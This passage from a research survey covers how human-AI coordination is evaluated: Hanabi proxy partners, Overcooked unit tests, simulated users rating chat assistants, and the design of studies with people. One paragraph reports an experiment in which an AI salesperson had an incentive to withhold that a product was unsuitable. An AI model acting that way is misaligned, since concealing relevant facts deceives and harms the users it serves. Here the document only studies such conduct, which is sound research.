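The third check is the weakest, because two players can give the same number of hints but choose different ones. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test is having people play with the proxies, which they left to future work. They also did not test the entrants with people, so the challenge does not yet show whether its ranking would hold with human partners.

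It also matters which people the proxies represent. The recordings come from the website hanab.live, where players follow a shared collection of strategies called the H-Group conventions. In the released two-player games, the average score was 23.4 and the lowest was 13. The BoardGameArena players whose games Hu and colleagues used averaged 15.88. An assistant could therefore do very well in the challenge and still confuse a beginner.

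The challenge has an optional second part in which entrants predict what people did in unseen games, so that prediction can be compared with cooperation. The table shows the two-player results for the researchers' own baselines. The methods that need human data used only the released games. Off-belief learning and other-play both discourage agents from inventing private conventions.

| Entrant | Mean score with proxies | Median score | Cross-entropy on human actions |
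| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by regularized self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The clone predicted people best but scored zero in at least half its games. The best response to a clone predicted people very badly but had the second-highest score. Across the seven entrants, the rank correlation between good prediction and a high score is about −0.2, so the entrants that predicted people better did not tend to cooperate better. This makes sense, because a good assistant doesn't have to do what a person would do in its place.

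The table also shows why it helps to report both the mean and the median. Other-play has a median of 19 but a mean of only 13.91 because it usually worked well with the proxies but sometimes failed completely, and someone choosing an assistant would want to know about those failures.

### Unit tests for rare situations

An average can hide serious failures if they are rare. Suppose a situation arises in one game out of 500 and always reduces the score to zero. An assistant with many users would fail regularly, but these failures would lower the average by only 0.2%, and a study with 300 games would have a 55% chance of never encountering one.

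Knott and colleagues addressed this in Overcooked with an idea from software engineering. Programmers write unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the right answer in a specific case. The researchers set up kitchen situations in which the right response is obvious and measured how often an assistant managed it. They wrote three types of test:

- **Unusual states.** The partner is holding a plate and a pot still needs an onion, which the assistant is in the best position to fetch. It should do so whatever kind of player the partner is.
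- **Unusual partners.** The partner insists on delivering a soup and the assistant is in the way, so it has to move.
- **Partners that the assistant must remember.** The partner has stopped playing. A single moment of the game doesn't reveal this, so the assistant has to notice that nothing has changed for some time and take over.

None of the trained assistants passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-built planning program passed 86% of the first type of test, 95% of the second and 75% of the third, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

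The tests often disagreed with the average reward that assistants earned with a separate set of human models. Besides the effect of varied starting states, Knott and colleagues found that training with a mixture of clones and planning models gave a much higher average reward than training with clones alone, but about the same test scores. They suspect that the reward rose because the separate set was also half clones and half planning models. Average reward depends on which models are used for evaluation, so assistants trained with a similar mixture have an advantage.

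Unit tests can cover only situations their designers thought of, and passing every test would not prove that an assistant is robust. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with more than one reasonable response. Much of coordination is agreeing on one of several reasonable plans, so the tests measure basic competence better than they measure the ability to settle on a plan with someone.

### Simulated ratings of chat assistants

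Conversations rarely have a score, so a simulated test of a chat assistant must simulate the user's opinion as well as the user's messages. Dou and colleagues measured how closely simulated opinions match real ones. They paid 107 people to chat with nine assistants about math problems or documents they were writing and to rate each assistant from 1 to 10, which produced 909 rated conversations. They then had GPT-4o play the users with the same assistants and rate the simulated conversations.

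Individual ratings are noisy. Two people who used the same assistant for the same writing topic gave ratings more than one point apart 42% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged ratings within 27 groups, each pairing one assistant with one of three difficulty levels for tutoring or one of three document types for writing. With a plain simulated user, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator received a profile of a particular user, with details such as their message length and how they gave feedback. Real students wrote an average of 16 words per message, compared with 90 for the plain simulator and 24 for the one with profiles.

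Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge, GPT-4o. Its ratings of the real conversations had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing, so even a perfect simulator would probably not have done much better than this.

For the writing tasks, a high correlation between simulated and human ratings may show only that the simulated ratings separate bad assistants from the rest, not that they can rank the good ones. People gave similar ratings to seven of the nine assistants and lower ones to the other two, both small models from Microsoft's Phi-3 family. If the six Phi-3 groups came last in both rankings and the simulated ratings ordered the other 21 groups at random, the correlation would still average about 0.52, close to the plain simulator's 0.55. Dou and colleagues also used their best simulators to rank 18 assistants. For the quality of the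 interaction in writing tasks, 17 of them received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10, too close for a meaningful ranking.

The profiles may also have made the test easier. GPT-4o wrote each profile from a real conversation, so the profile could hint at how well that conversation had gone. For example, if a poor assistant frustrated a user, that user's profile might describe critical feedback. Agreement with people could be lower for a new assistant that no one has used yet.

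Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, asked instead whether simulations correctly predict what affects a conversation. They ran 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as when it played a salesperson who could earn more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable. They varied the AI's characteristics, including its transparency (whether the user sometimes saw its reasoning). In the simulations, they also varied how extraverted and agreeable the user was.

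The user's personality mattered most in the simulated negotiations, where agreeable candidates got worse deals, but with real people it was the AI's characteristics, especially its transparency. The mix of participants may explain part of this difference. Half of the simulated users had low agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 people did, so the human study could hardly have detected a strong effect of agreeableness.

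That can't explain the results of the sales conversations, because the researchers controlled transparency in both studies. In simulation, a language-model judge rated a transparent AI as less truthful. When real people took part, the judge rated it as more truthful, but the participants themselves rated it as less so. The simulation therefore gave the wrong direction for the effect on the judge's ratings, and those ratings did not reflect how people felt. Cohen and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's reasoning can make people more aware that its goals differ from theirs. The evidence is limited because each scenario had only 58 participants across five versions of the AI, about 12 per version, and the statistical method did not test whether individual effects were significant.

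### Four ways to judge a human model

Predicting recorded actions is the easiest test of a human model to run and repeat. It shows whether the model captures people's choices in situations they reached, but not in situations a new assistant might create. A model can also score well just by predicting that people will wait.

The result also depends on whose actions the model has to predict. Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, gave language models 15 positions from a game in which two hunters each choose to pursue a stag or a hare. The stag is worth 5 points to each hunter if both pursue it and nothing to a hunter who pursues it alone, while the hare is always worth 1 point. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.60 with expert judges, but 30 ordinary participants reached only 0.07 with the same experts.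 The model may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for an expert but a poor one for most of the participants.

Comparing a model's skill with people's, when the model acts alone or with a copy of itself, is a useful check on its overall behavior. In Minecraft, this check showed that clones built too slowly, even though they predicted people well, and that reward-based models built too fast. But matching human skill is not enough, because two players can earn the same score with different conventions. For example, an efficient agent that pauses often enough will match the average person's score without making the same choices.

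Cross-play between several assistants and several human models can show that an assistant has overfitted to its training partner, as it did for chat assistants trained with a plain role-player. It can't establish which human model is most realistic, because an assistant that relies on an error shared by all the models will do well with every one of them. Cross-play between AI agents can also be misleading about how well they perform with people, as it was in Kang and colleagues' comparison of fictitious co-play and E3T.

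Tests with real people measure what researchers ultimately care about, but they give only indirect evidence about the human model. An assistant may succeed because of its learning algorithm or its own skill, so a fair comparison of human models needs assistants that differ only in that model. Suh and colleagues made such a comparison for chat. Even then, a short study can miss rare failures. Knott and colleagues also found in early experiments that differences between players obscured differences in robustness unless the sample was very large.

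### Designing a study with people

In a within-subjects study, each person works with all the assistants, so the differences in skill that add noise to a between-subjects study largely cancel out. Suppose people's average scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, and chance adds a standard deviation of 20 to each game. If 20 people each play one game with each of two assistants, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 20²/20), or 6.3 points. A between-subjects study would need 65 people per assistant, 130 in total, to be as precise.

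The disadvantage of a within-subjects study is that people carry what they learn from one assistant to the next. Most recent Overcooked studies randomize the order, so that no assistant benefits more from practice on average. But if one assistant teaches people to pass onions across the counter, the next may still score higher because of it, while the first gains nothing in return. A between-subjects design avoids this problem. However, in Carroll and colleagues' between-subjects study, everyone played the five kitchens in the same order, so differences between kitchens may partly reflect practice.

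Many studies use a mixed design. Zhang and colleagues assigned each of their 73 participants to one of two kitchens, where the participant played one game with each of six kinds of agent. For each game, the program picked one of eight separately trained agents of that kind. Training involves chance, so a study with a single agent per method might only show that one training run happened to go well. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) reports a similar precaution, using five training runs per method in a study with 40 participants.

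How much practice people get with each assistant determines what a study measures. If they play only one game with each, the study measures how well they work with an unfamiliar partner. The participants in *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) played 16 rounds, each with a different agent, which gives many comparisons per person but little time to get used to any agent. Wang and colleagues had people play eight consecutive games with each assistant, enough to see improvement. But both partners can learn during those games, so a rising score alone doesn't show which of them adapted.

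Over 90% of Yu and colleagues' participants had never played Overcooked, so they needed the free play before the scored games, but it also gave them time to learn the assistants' habits. Each person then played 24 scored games, six with each assistant. Repeated games make each person's average more precise, but 12 people playing six games each with an assistant still represent only 12 styles of play.

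Speed can also distort the comparison. In earlier tests, Yu and colleagues found that people disliked assistants much faster than themselves and felt they were contributing little themselves, so they made each assistant wait seven steps before every move. In Hanabi, a program's response time could reveal that it is not a person. Hu and colleagues gave all players random usernames and made both programs pause before each move, longer when several moves looked about equally good.

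Researchers also have to decide which games to exclude. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 of 300 games after inspecting the data, and this affected whether one of their main comparisons was significant. Rules that don't depend on judging how someone played are safer. The TALENTS study, described in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), excluded people who were inactive or who failed "trap" questions designed to catch inattention.

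Most studies record both the team's score and people's opinions. Scores are objective, but a person may want something other than a high score, so Yu and colleagues treated people's feedback as the more fundamental measure. Opinions can also reveal problems that scores don't capture. After each game, Zhang and colleagues asked people whether the agent had adapted to them, got in their way or frustrated them.

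Assistants' scores and people's opinions of them often agree. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with a new assistant and two older ones. The new assistant averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for the others, and 48 people chose it as their favorite. But the two measures can differ, as when people found Jha and colleagues' cross-environment agent the least frustrating even though another agent scored higher. Which of those two agents is the better assistant depends on whether the person cares more about how many soups they make or how pleasant it is to make them.
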